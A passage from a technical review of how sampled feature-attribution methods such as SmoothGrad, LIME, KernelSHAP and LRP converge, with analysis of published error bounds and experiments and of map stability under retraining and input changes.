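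However, an error of 0.1·G can be large compared with the expected map. G is the length of the steepest gradient anywhere, while the expected map is an average, so slopes of opposite sign cancel. If the expected map has length 0.1·G, the bound allows an error as large as the map itself. The bound also doesn't restrict where the error falls, so it could all be at one pixel.

For C-LIME, the variant of LIME that fits a linear function to the model's outputs under Gaussian noise, Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound with an extra factor of d. For outputs between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, it is

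m ≥ C·d·ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²

Some such factor is unavoidable because each SmoothGrad sample contains d slopes, while each C-LIME sample contains a single output. A linear fit with d weights and an intercept needs at least d + 1 outputs. For the image above, that means more than 150,000 runs of the network, which is a good reason to switch whole patches on and off, as LIME does.

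The bound's dependence on σ seems to be an artifact of the proof. For an input of length 1, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by a million. But when Agarwal and colleagues tried noise variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the bankruptcy data, both methods converged faster with less noise. They suspect the discrepancy comes from their worst-case treatment of the regression. Convergence was also slower for a network they had stopped training early, at 86% accuracy instead of 96%.

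In their experiments on three datasets, the SmoothGrad and C-LIME maps came into close agreement at about 100 samples, far fewer than the bounds require. With 100 samples, the vector inequality guarantees only an error below 0.38·G. The gap arises partly because the bounds allow for the steepest possible gradients, while the actual error depends on how much the gradients vary around the input. The networks had ten units per hidden layer and at most 15 input features, so 100 samples shouldn't be taken as a rule for image networks.

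### Shapley values from sampled orders and subsets

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders and 1,048,576 subsets, so for models with more features people estimate the average from a sample. The algorithm that Maleki and colleagues analyse draws orders at random, computes every feature's contribution in each order, and averages the results. These averages converge to the Shapley values as the number of sampled orders grows.

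In the example x₁·x₂ + x₁, the two orders give the contributions (2, 6) and (8, 0), so each feature's contribution has a range of 6. By Hoeffding's formula, 266 sampled orders are then enough to bring one score within 0.5 of its exact value with 95% probability. Both orders give contributions that sum to 8, so completeness holds after a single sample and a correct sum is not evidence of convergence.

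Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP samples subsets of features instead of orders. It records the model's output for each sampled subset S and fits an additive function with one weight per feature, forcing the weights to satisfy completeness. If S is drawn with probability proportional to 1/[(d choose |S|)·|S|·(d − |S|)], the weights converge to the Shapley values.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, compare KernelSHAP with an unbiased version, whose estimates are correct on average at any sample size. They prove that the unbiased version's variance is inversely proportional to the number of subsets. They could not prove the same for the original, though its variance followed that pattern in their measurements and its bias was negligible. On four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and 1,269 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. *Shapley Values*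 (2025) notes that if the output is exactly additive in the features, the original regression recovers the Shapley values without error once the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine the weights. The unbiased version would still have sampling error, which helps to explain why it needs more samples.

Covert and Lee also propose following each sampled subset with its complement. With this pairing, the original KernelSHAP needed about nine times fewer samples on average. They state that pairing lowers the variance of every score for any model, but their proof covers only an intermediate term of the regression. Li and colleagues derive the exact condition under which pairing lowers the variance of the unbiased version, and they find cases where it makes the estimates worse. Pairing helps if the output never changes sign. If the output for a subset is always the negative of the output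 for its complement, the second evaluation adds no information, and pairing doubles the variance for the same amount of computing.

Covert and Lee suggest stopping once the largest standard deviation among the estimates is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. The rule is practical and adapts to the model, but it relies on an estimated variance, so it could stop too early in the rare-event case above. It also has no finite-sample guarantee, because Hoeffding's formula assumes that m was fixed beforehand.

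### Newer guarantees, and the limit they share

In 2025, *Shapley Values* proved that the errors of the original KernelSHAP become normally distributed as the number of subsets grows, a question that Covert and Lee had left open. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen et al., 2025) gave finite-sample guarantees for KernelSHAP and its variants. The original version previously had no such bounds.

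The guarantees cover more than one kind of error. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) presents Leverage SHAP, which needs a number of model evaluations nearly proportional to the number of features. Its theorem bounds how much worse the regression fits with the estimated scores than with the true ones. The distance between the estimated and true scores also depends on how well an additive function can fit the model's outputs.

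Li and colleagues bound the Euclidean error of the scores directly. If outputs lie between −B and B, their basic estimator needs at most

4·d·D·(B/ε)²·ln(2/δ)

evaluations, where D is a number that stays below π² for Shapley values. Earlier bounds had an additional logarithm of d, which Li and colleagues trace to the union bound. The estimator has to draw subsets of size k with probability proportional to 1/√(k(d − k)).

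For 20 features, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 182,000 evaluations. Evaluating every subset takes 1,048,576 and has no sampling error. The 2019 bound for random orders gives about 107,000 orders of 20 evaluations each, or 2.1 million evaluations, about twice as many as the exact computation. With ten features there are only 1,024 subsets, so there is little reason to sample.

Li and colleagues tested their methods on tree models with 32 to 3,072 features, for which a fast algorithm computes exact Shapley values. Unbiased KernelSHAP could be significantly more accurate than their adaptive method at estimating Shapley values, which suggests that better estimators are possible.

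All these theorems assume that the output for each subset of features is already defined, which requires a rule for absent features. KernelSHAP commonly uses the interventional rule. For f(x) = x₁, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, its estimates converge to (1, 0) under this rule and (½, ½) under the conditional rule, so sampling more subsets doesn't remove the difference. The data used to replace absent features also affect the limit. If someone draws the replacements from a fixed set of 100 records, the estimates converge to the Shapley values defined by those records, even if the records are unusual.

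### Running a sampled method again

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured how maps change with the settings of seven attribution methods. It used 1,735 photographs and four image networks, two of them trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input. Changing only the random seed often changed LIME's maps. SmoothGrad's maps looked stable as the number of samples rose from 50 to 800, but the scores of individual pixels still changed. The maps at 50 and 800 samples differed more than five times as much for a standard ResNet-50 as for its adversarially trained counterpart.

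They also scored each map by inserting pixels into a blank image in order of attribution and recording how quickly the class probability rose. Averaged over all 1,735 photographs, LIME's score varied 130 times as much when they changed the number of image patches as when they changed the seed. This would be expected if the seed causes only sampling error, which largely cancels in the average, whereas a different number of patches changes the expected map for every image. The average over a dataset can therefore be stable even if the maps for single images, such as a scan a doctor is reading, are unreliable.

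Sampling more orders or subsets cannot remove the variation in Shapley estimates that comes from refitting the model. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) refitted models on different splits of the same data and compared the SHAP rankings. On a cancer dataset, the three highest-ranked genes changed from split to split, although each model classified its test cases perfectly. In a simulation with ten informative features among 1,000, the most informative feature scored zero in a single fitted tree model. When they combined the scores from 1,000 refits on resampled data, that feature ranked first. SHAP values can be computed exactly for tree models, so a score of zero can be free of sampling error and still depend on which model the training run produced.

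## Convergence of averaged relevance propagation maps

Applying Hoeffding's inequality to averaged LRP maps requires upper and lower bounds on LRP scores. The basic LRP rule has no such bounds, since its fractions can grow without limit. Binder and colleagues derive bounds for two other rules, LRP-β and LRP-γ. They posted the analysis in 2025 and presented a later version at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. The theorems for the two rules are the same in both versions, but many of the experimental numbers changed.

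### Two sharing rules

Let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of input i to neuron j, as in the basic rule. LRP-β divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. Input i receives this fraction of neuron j's relevance:

(1 + β) · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻

Here z⁺ keeps only the positive contributions and z⁻ only the negative ones, with the rest set to zero. If a neuron has contributions of both signs, its positive fractions sum to 1 + β and its negative ones to −β, so the total is one. With β = 0, inputs with negative contributions receive no relevance.

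LRP-γ keeps a single denominator but gives positive contributions extra weight:

(zᵢⱼ + γ·zᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ + γ·zₖⱼ⁺)

LRP-γ equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches LRP-β with β = 0 as γ grows. For contributions of 6 and −2, the basic rule gives 1.5 and −0.5. LRP-γ with γ = 100 gives 1.003 and −0.003, close to the 1 and 0 that LRP-β gives for β = 0. For β = 1, LRP-β gives 2 and −1.

### One matrix per layer

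The fractions for one layer form a matrix M, with a row for each neuron and a column for each of its inputs. The whole map is then a product:

q · Mₙ · Mₙ₋₁ · … · M₁

The vector q selects the output to explain. For a single class, it has a 1 in that class's position and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule gives the gradient the same form, q · Wₙ · Dₙ₋₁ · Wₙ₋₁ · … · D₁ · W₁, where W holds a layer's weights and D has a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. LRP replaces the weights with fractions and passes relevance through the ReLUs unchanged.

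In a small example, a network has two pixels, both equal to 1, and two hidden neurons. The pixels contribute 3 and −1 to the first hidden neuron and −1 and 3 to the second, so both neurons have the value 2. The output multiplies these values by 3 and −1, which gives contributions of 6 and −2 and an output of 4. With β = 1, the output passes 2 and −1 back to the hidden neurons, whose rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The map is 2 · (2, −1) − 1 · (−1, 2) = (5, −4).

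| Rule | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-β, β = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| LRP-β, β = 1 | 5 | −4 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 100 | 1.007 | −0.007 |
| Basic rule | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Every row of the table sums to one because every row of every matrix does. This is relevance conservation in matrix form. It holds exactly only without bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. Binder and colleagues set these to zero in the backward pass for LRP-β.

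If we multiply all the first layer's weights by 10, every contribution to a hidden neuron grows tenfold, so the fractions stay the same, while the gradient grows tenfold. The constant fractions are the basic reason LRP-β can have a value range that does not depend on the weights.

With β = 0 the matrices have no negative entries, so each row is a probability distribution. The map then gives the probability that a random walk from the output back through the layers ends at each pixel. Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework*, generalise this kind of interpretation by recasting backward attribution as a two-player game on an enlarged network graph. They obtain both gradients and the whole LRP-β family (written with α = 1 + β) from the paths of the game.

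LRP-ε, which adds a small constant ε to the basic rule's denominator, is not weight-independent in this way. If a neuron has contributions of 100 and −99 and ε is 0.01, the fractions are about 99 and −98. Dividing all the weights by 10,000 leaves contributions of 0.01 and −0.0099. ε now dominates the denominator, so the fractions shrink to about 0.99 and −0.98.

### Why singular values give a loose bound

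The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A product of matrices can stretch a vector by at most the product of their largest singular values, which gives a simple bound on the length of the map. For a layer with R output neurons, Binder and colleagues prove that the largest singular value under LRP-β is at most

√R · √((1 + β)² + β²)

This bound contains no weights, but √R is large. The first layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 64 · 112 · 112 = 802,816 outputs, so √R is 896 for that layer. The full bound multiplies such factors over all the layers. With β = 0, every score lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is far too large.

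Binder and colleagues argue that the √R is unavoidable because any conserving rule has a singular value of √(R/S), where S is the number of inputs to the layer. They prove the slightly weaker claim that the transposed matrix stretches a vector of S equal entries by √(R/S). For example, if two neurons both pass all their relevance to the first of two inputs, the singular values are √2 and 0, while √(R/S) is 1. The largest singular value is still at least √(R/S), so a single layer's bound must grow with R when S is fixed.

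The factors √(R/S) need not compound across layers, because one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs and the factors cancel along the network. For 150,528 inputs and 1,000 classes, their product is √(1,000/150,528) ≈ 0.08. With β = 0, the product of all the matrices again has non-negative rows that sum to one, so its largest singular value is at most the square root of the number of classes, however wide the hidden layers are. Bounding each layer separately allows for a worst case in every layer at once, but those worst cases cannot all occur together.

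### Bounding the scores directly

The better bound follows the relevance itself. Let P be the sum of the positive scores in some layer and N the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. Under LRP-β, a neuron with a positive score passes back at most 1 + β times that score as positive relevance and β times as negative relevance. For a neuron with a negative score, the signs are reversed. One layer further back, the sums are therefore at most

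P′ = (1 + β)·P + β·N and N′ = β·P + (1 + β)·N

With β = 0 neither sum can grow, so P stays at 1 and N at 0. Every pixel's score lies between 0 and 1, and the value range is 1 for a network of any depth.

For β above 0, Binder and colleagues apply these steps layer by layer and obtain the following range for n layers:

2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

The derivation of this formula replaces a factor β² with the larger (1 + β)² at every layer, which simplifies the expression but makes the bound much looser in a deep network. Adding the two equations above gives P′ + N′ = (1 + 2β)·(P + N), so the total amount of relevance, ignoring signs, grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2β per layer, and the range is at most (1 + 2β)ⁿ. In the two-layer example with β = 1, this bound is 9, which equals the gap between the scores 5 and −4, while the published formula gives 12. As β shrinks to zero, the published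 formula approaches 2ⁿ⁻¹, while the smaller bound approaches 1, the actual range at β = 0.

### The condition on γ

LRP-γ needs an extra condition because its denominator can still be close to zero. Suppose a neuron has one positive contribution of 1 and negative contributions that sum to −100. With γ = 100, the denominator is 101 − 100 = 1, so the positive input receives 101 times the neuron's relevance and the negative inputs together receive −100 times it. If the negative contributions sum to −101, the rule divides by zero.

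The theorem excludes such neurons by requiring that, in every neuron with any positive contributions, their sum exceed the absolute value of the sum of the negative contributions divided by √γ. The neuron above fails this condition at γ = 100, because 1 is less than 100/10, and would meet it only if γ exceeded 10,000. How large γ must be depends on the weights and the image, so the bound depends indirectly on the weights.

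If the condition holds, the published range is

2ⁿ⁻¹ · b(γ)ⁿ⁻¹ · [ (1 + γ)/(1 + γ − √γ) + 1/(√γ − 1) ]

where b(γ) is the larger of the two fractions in the brackets. For γ = 100 these are 1.11 and 0.11, so the range grows by a factor of 2.22 per layer. It can be tightened in the same way as the range for LRP-β. Under the condition, a neuron's positive fractions sum to at most 1.11, and since all its fractions sum to one, the negative ones sum to at least −0.11. The total amount of relevance therefore grows by at most 1.22 per layer.

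### What the ranges come to in a deep network

For a gradient, the analysis uses a range of 2·Lⁿ⁻¹ times the product of the spectral norms (largest singular values) of the layers' weight matrices. L is the steepest slope of the activation function and equals 1 for a ReLU.

The 2025 version argues that this product is large because weight matrices have many entries. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squared weights, which is about √R·σ for R independent weights with standard deviation σ. This is an upper bound on the spectral norm but can be far above it. Networks also do not start training with the same σ at every layer width. He scaling, a standard choice for ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the layer's number of inputs. A Gaussian layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then has a Frobenius norm of about 44.7 but a spectral norm of only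 about 2√2 ≈ 2.83, and the spectral norm stays near that value for square layers of any large width.

The table compares the ranges for 50 layers. The gradient row applies at initialisation, since training changes the norms.

| Method | Published growth per layer | Published range | Range from total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-β, β = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP-β, β = 1 | 4 | 10³⁰ | 7 · 10²³ |
| LRP-γ, γ = 100 | 2.22 | 10¹⁷ | 21,000 |
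| LRP-γ, γ = 1,000 | 2.07 | 3 · 10¹⁵ | 24 |
| Gradient with He scaling | 2.83 | 8 · 10²² | – |

So the range for LRP-β with β = 1 does not depend on the weights, but at initialisation it is larger than the gradient's. Only β = 0 has a range that could be useful in practice at this depth.

Even there, the guarantee is weak. For scores with a range of 1, 100 samples and a 5% chance of failure, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in a pixel's score at √(ln 40 / 200) = 0.136. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 scores that sum to one, so the mean score is about 0.00002, and the bound is almost 7,000 times as large. Reducing the bound to the mean score would take about 4.6 billion samples.

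### What a variance-based bound would change

Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.00002 cannot vary much, but Hoeffding's inequality does not use this fact. The square of such a score is never larger than the score, so the variance is at most the mean. Chebyshev's inequality then reduces the error bound for an average pixel from 0.136 to 0.002, without further assumptions about the network.

The same argument bounds the error of the whole map. The expected scores sum to one, so the variances sum to at most one, and the expected squared distance between the averaged map and the expected map is at most 1/m. For 100 samples, the root-mean-square distance is at most 0.1, whereas it would be 30 if every pixel were off by the 0.136 that Hoeffding's inequality allows. This stronger guarantee is also independent of the weights, but it can be too weak to use, because a map with its relevance spread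 evenly over all the pixels has a length of only 0.0045.

An error bound comparable in size to the actual scores would have to use their actual variance. If the standard deviation s of a pixel's score is typically about equal to its mean, 0.00002, then Chebyshev's inequality limits the error at 100 samples to 0.000009, or 45% of the mean. But s depends on the network, the image and the noise, so the bound would no longer be independent of the weights.

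The comparison with gradients would change too. Under He scaling, ReLUs set about half of the gradient entries to zero at each layer of a backward pass, and the variance of the weights compensates, so the gradient's typical length stays roughly constant across layers. Its worst-case bound, however, grows 2.83-fold with each layer. A proof based on ranges therefore cannot establish that gradients actually vary more than LRP scores.

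### Where the relevance starts

The theorems assume that the relevance at the output sums to one. In practice, LRP usually starts from the class score. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, checks an LRP map by testing whether its scores sum to the model's output. If the class score is 15, the range for β = 0 is 15 instead of 1. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 then multiplies every score by 10, even though the fractions don't depend on the size of the weights.

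Even for the fractions, independence means only that the same range covers every choice of weights. The scores still depend on the weights. Because the range also covers random weights, it is not evidence that a map reflects what the network learned.

### The experiment

To see whether the methods differ in practice, Binder and colleagues drew two separate sets of m perturbed copies of each image. For each method, they averaged the maps in each set and measured the Euclidean distance between the two averages. They call this distance a lower bound because it is at most the sum of the two averages' sampling errors. With independent samples, it is typically √2 times the error of one average, so it is also a fair estimate of sampling error.

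The experiments used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and three pretrained networks: the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and the newer EfficientNet-V2-S, and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. The copies of each image had either Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 or random changes to brightness and colour. Each average contained 25, 50 or 100 maps, because users of SmoothGrad and test-time augmentation typically take tens of samples. The attribution methods were the squared gradient, gradient times input, LRP-β with β = 0 and 1, and LRP-γ with γ = 100 and 1,000.

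The results are ratios of medians over the images. A ratio above 1 means the gradient-based averages were further apart than the LRP averages. The table gives the ratios for the squared gradient on ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise. For the normalised rows, Binder and colleagues first scaled each averaged map to length 1.

| Comparison | Version | m = 25 | m = 50 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised, β = 0 | 2025 | 447 | 546 | 655 |
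| Unnormalised, β = 0 | 2026 | 434 | 447 | 463 |
| Normalised, β = 0 | 2025 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Normalised, β = 0 | 2026 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Normalised, β = 1 | 2025 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Normalised, β = 1 | 2026 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Units and the large ratios

The ratio of 447 compares quantities in different units, so it does not show a decisive advantage for LRP. A squared gradient measures the squared change in the class score per unit of pixel value. If we store pixels as numbers from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and divide the first layer's weights by 255, the network's predictions and the LRP fractions stay the same. But every squared gradient shrinks by a factor of 65,025, so the ratio would fall from 447 to 0.007.

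This rescaling does not change gradient times input, but multiplying all the class scores by 10 makes gradient times input 10 times larger while leaving the predicted class the same. The ratio of about 337 for gradient times input on ResNet-50 in the 2025 version therefore also depends on the choice of scale for the class scores.

The statistical test cannot settle this. Binder and colleagues used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences between two methods by size and checks whether one sign dominates. Many of the p-values are about 1.7 · 10⁻¹⁶⁵, the smallest value the test can give for 1,000 pairs, which means that the gradient's distance was larger for every image. Changing the units can reverse the result for every image, and the p-value for the opposite conclusion would be just as small.

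Ratios between two LRP rules are easier to interpret, because both rules distribute the same starting relevance. Dividing 447 by 69, the corresponding ratio for β = 1, shows that averages with β = 1 lay about 6.5 times as far apart as averages with β = 0. The factor was 3.3 for EfficientNet and 7.3 for Swin. The worst-case ranges for 50 layers differ by a factor of 10³⁰, so they indicate very little about how much the scores vary in these networks.

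The 2025 results for photometric changes may also be unreliable. In all three networks, the quotient for photometric changes was within 1% of the quotient for Gaussian noise, which would happen if the LRP maps in the photometric comparison had come from the noisy copies. In the 2026 version, the quotients for noise barely changed, but those for photometric changes became 11.4 for ResNet-50, 1.9 for EfficientNet and 9.2 for Swin. The 2026 figures seem safer to use.

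### What remains after normalisation

Scaling each average to length 1 removes the units and leaves only the pattern of the map. In the 2025 version, LRP-β with β = 0 kept an advantage over the squared gradient on all three networks, with ratios between 2.1 and 5.1. With β = 1, the ratios were mostly between 1 and 2, and on ResNet-50 they started at 1.0 for noise and 0.9 for photometric changes. On Swin, the squared gradient had the advantage over LRP-γ, with ratios of 0.3 to 0.4.

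The 2026 version weakens the case for LRP under Gaussian noise. With β = 0, its advantage over the squared gradient shrinks to a factor of 1.1 to 2.0, and with β = 1 the squared gradient converges faster on all three networks. Under photometric changes, LRP-β still converges faster, by factors of 1.5 to 4.2. It converges faster than gradient times input in every case, by factors of 2.4 to 8.2. Whether LRP-β converges faster therefore depends on β, the perturbation and the gradient method it is compared with.

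LRP-γ performs worst. On EfficientNet with Gaussian noise and γ = 1,000, the unnormalised ratio against the squared gradient was 2,218 to 3,291 in 2025, but in 2026 it was 0.9 for 25 samples and 0.4 for 100. If the gradient's error halved as the number of samples quadrupled, the LRP-γ error did not fall. This can happen when a rule sometimes divides by a number near zero.

The 2025 experiments were run without checking whether the condition on γ held. The later version adds a variant called lifted LRP-γ, which computes the smallest allowed γ for each neuron and raises γ to that value where necessary. On Swin with Gaussian noise and γ = 1,000, lifting raised the normalised ratio from about 0.2 to between 2.1 and 2.3. On EfficientNet it restored an unnormalised ratio of 878 to 1,297, but the normalised ratio still fell from 1.6 at 25 samples to 1.0 at 100. These results are good evidence that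 violations of the condition caused much of the slow convergence. But a neuron with a very large γ follows almost the same rule as β = 0, and on ResNet-50 the lifted ratios are nearly identical to those for β = 0, so part of the improvement may come from using a different rule.

### Ratios that grow with the number of samples

If the scores of both methods have finite variance, both errors eventually fall as 1/√m, and the ratio of the squared gradient's error to the LRP error should not depend on m. In the 2025 results for ResNet-50 with noise, the unnormalised ratio for β = 0 grew from 447 to 655 as m went from 25 to 100. If the LRP error halved, as 1/√m predicts, the squared gradient's error fell by only about 27%.

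Rare, very steep slopes could have this effect, because squaring makes them more extreme and a small sample often contains none. However, the 2026 ratio grew by only 7% over the same range of m. For gradient times input, the unnormalised ratio was flat in both versions. The strong growth in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that LRP converges at a faster rate. A faster rate doesn't follow from the theorems either, since Hoeffding's inequality gives every method the same 1/√m rate.

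For normalised gradient times input, the ratio for β = 0 on ResNet-50 with noise grew in both versions, from 5.5 to 8.2 in the more recent one. The normalisation may explain this. The positive and negative scores of gradient times input largely cancel in an average, so with few samples the sampling error can be larger than the expected map. Scaling two such averages to length 1 then gives two nearly unrelated patterns, about √2 apart. Their distance cannot shrink much until the error falls to about the size of the expected map, while the distance between LRP averages is already falling.

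### What the analysis claims

Binder and colleagues say they do not aim to establish which attribution method is better in general or which criteria should decide the choice. They write that the choice depends on the use case and involves trade-offs between measures that their analysis does not cover. They also note that their theorems do not cover the normalised comparisons, and in their conclusion they call for a theoretical explanation of the advantage they saw in those comparisons.

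The stated practical benefit is less computation, since a method that converges faster needs fewer samples. The number of samples needed falls by a factor equal to the square of the normalised ratio. For β = 0 on ResNet-50 with noise and 25 samples, the 2025 ratio of 2.2 would mean that LRP needs about a fifth as many samples as the squared gradient. With the 2026 ratio of 1.1, it would need about 17% fewer.

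## Stability: whether a map stays the same when it should

A stable map should stay nearly the same under four common changes: recomputing it with new random draws, changing the input slightly, retraining the network with another seed or data sample, and deliberately altering the input or the model to change the map but not the output.

Each example below is unstable under exactly one of these changes. In the table, deliberate alteration covers only input changes that are too small to see and leave the output exactly the same. Training always arrives at the same function, except in the third row.

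| Example | New draws | Slight random input change | Retraining | Deliberate alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley estimate for x₁·x₂ + x₁ from one random order | unstable | stable | stable | stable |
| Gradient of x + 0.001·sin(1000x) | stable | unstable | stable | stable |
| Gradient of a model that uses one of two identical features | stable | stable | unstable | stable |
| Gradient of v·x + sin(u·x) for an image x | stable | stable | stable | unstable |

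At the input (2, 3), the Shapley estimate is (2, 6) or (8, 0), depending on the order drawn. For a fixed order, a small change in the input changes the estimate only slightly. The slope of the sine function in the second row can go from 2 to 0 when x changes by 0.003. But the function always increases, so no two inputs have the same output, and nobody can change the map without also changing the output. In the third row, one training run gives f = x₁ and another gives f = x₂. Within each run the gradient is the same at every input, but it is (1, 0) after the first run and (0, 1) after the second.

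In the last row, u is a vector of length 1 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, and v is perpendicular to it. The gradient is v + cos(u·x)·u. If u·x = 0, adding π·u to the image changes each value by 0.008, about 2 of 255 brightness levels. The output stays the same because sin π = sin 0, but the gradient changes from v + u to v − u, which nearly reverses the map if v is short. Random noise of the same length typically changes u·x by only 0.008, so it hardly affects the gradient.

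In practice, the kinds overlap more than they do in the table. An attacker usually has to preserve only the predicted class, and a map that withstands every change of a given size also withstands random changes of that size.

A convergence guarantee bounds the sampling error, so it ensures only that a map stays stable when the samples are redrawn. The three gradients in the table have no sampling error, but each is unstable in another way.

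A map that never varies between runs can still be wrong. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, explained a random forest's predictions of who survived the Titanic. They checked whether the top features were sex and passenger class, which historical analyses treat as the most influential. SHAP was deterministic here, so its top features matched those two on every run for 23 of 50 passengers and on no run for the other 27. Some of the 27 maps may still be correct, since age could matter more for a particular passenger, but rerunning SHAP can't show whether they are.

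### Small and deliberate changes to the input

Smoothing can make the expected map stable under small changes to the input. Let S(x) be SmoothGrad's expected map at x, and let G be the greatest length of the model's gradient. Agarwal and colleagues state the bound

‖S(x) − S(x′)‖ ≤ (G / 2σ) · ‖x − x′‖

Doubling the noise σ halves the bound, which does not depend on the number of features. The same bound applies to C-LIME, which has the same limit.

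The dependence on 1/σ is right, but the constant is too small. For f(x) = |x| with σ = 1, the expected gradient is 0 at x = 0 and 0.080 at x = 0.1, a difference larger than the bound of 0.05. The constant √(2/π)·G/σ, or about 0.80·G/σ, always works. For unit vectors a and b, the a-component of the map changes along b at the rate E[(a·∇f(x + ε))·(b·ε)]/σ², by Stein's lemma. This rate is at most √(2/π)·G/σ in size because the gradient term is at most G in size and the mean size of b·ε is σ·√(2/π).

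For images, the guarantee is weak even with the right constant. Two expected maps differ by at most 2G, so with σ = 0.15 the bound adds information only for changes shorter than 0.38. A change of that length, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, moves each by about 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level. SmoothGrad also would not fix the last example in the table. With σ = 0.15 it multiplies the cosine by 0.989, so the deliberate change still nearly reverses the map.

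The bound also leaves out sampling error, which adds to the difference between two computed maps. This may explain why Agarwal and colleagues needed fewer samples to get robust maps when they used less noise, although less noise weakens the bound on the expected map.

The bound is worst-case, so it covers deliberate changes to the input as well as random ones, but not changes to the model. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, cite earlier work in which minimal changes to an image could create arbitrary maps. Ye points out that stability under retraining does not imply robustness to such changes.

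### Soft stability: whether the prediction survives

Some stability guarantees concern the model's prediction instead of the map's scores. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) reduce a map to its highest-scoring features, a quarter of them in their experiments. They mask the rest and record the model's prediction. Then they reveal up to r of the masked features and check whether the prediction changes. In one example, a Vision Transformer, an image network that works on patches, recognises a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but its prediction changes to coral reef when three more patches are revealed.

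An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if no set of up to r additional features changes the prediction. Soft stability instead measures the stability rate, the share of those sets that leave the prediction unchanged. Computing the rate exactly requires testing every set, and an image with 196 patches, 49 of them selected, has 529,544 sets of up to three additional patches.

Jin and colleagues therefore draw N of the sets at random and count how many preserve the prediction. Each draw contributes 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's formula for the sample size applies with a value range of 1. For any model and any number of features, 185 sets are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.1 with at least 95% probability. That error is tolerable for a rate between 0 and 1, but it would be much larger than the score of a single pixel in a relevance map.

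Their certificate for hard stability needs even fewer draws, but it doesn't prove hard stability, which requires that no set change the prediction. If 29 random sets all preserve the prediction, one can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the sets would change it. In the example above, that could be up to about 53,000 sets.

In tests on image networks, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than a random selection of patches. On RoBERTa, a language model, the methods' stability rates were hard to distinguish. Averaging the classifier's outputs over randomly masked inputs often raised the rate with little loss of accuracy, as long as each feature was unmasked at least half of the time. The explanation then applies to the averaged classifier rather than the original, as with SmoothGrad.

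A high stability rate doesn't mean the scores are stable. Two runs of LIME could select different patches and both have a rate of 1. If a model always predicts the same class, every explanation has a rate of 1, including a random one. The definition also uses the prediction on the masked image as its reference, so an explanation can have a rate of 1 even when that prediction differs from the one on the full image. Soft stability is closer to the removal tests used for faithfulness than to any column of the table above.

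### Retraining the network

Two networks that differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training batches can produce very different maps for the same image. To measure this, Woerl and colleagues (2023) trained 30 copies of each of three image networks. For each image, they computed the mean map over the copies and the standard deviation of each pixel's score. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the Euclidean length of the mean map divided by the Euclidean length of the map of standard deviations.

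The table gives the average ratios for Imagenette, a set of ten classes from ImageNet. SmoothGrad here means smoothed Integrated Gradients.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

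The 30 ResNet18 copies were almost equally accurate, at 87.4% to 89.1%, but the noise in their gradient maps was about 70% larger than the signal. If the signal-to-noise ratio is R, the maps of two copies typically have a cosine similarity of about R²/(1 + R²), where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. For ResNet18, this gives 0.26 for the gradient, 0.13 for SHAP and 0.85 for Grad-CAM. These values are slightly too high because some noise remains after averaging 30 maps, so even unrelated maps would give a ratio of 0.18.

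LIME and SHAP often use random samples too, so part of their noise may be sampling error. The gradient is computed without sampling, so all of its variation comes from training. The initial weights are only one cause of that variation. When Woerl and colleagues kept them fixed and varied only the random choices during training, the ratio for ResNet18 rose from 0.69 to 0.83. In smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing, extra width reduced the noise, while extra layers, ReLUs and max-pooling increased it.

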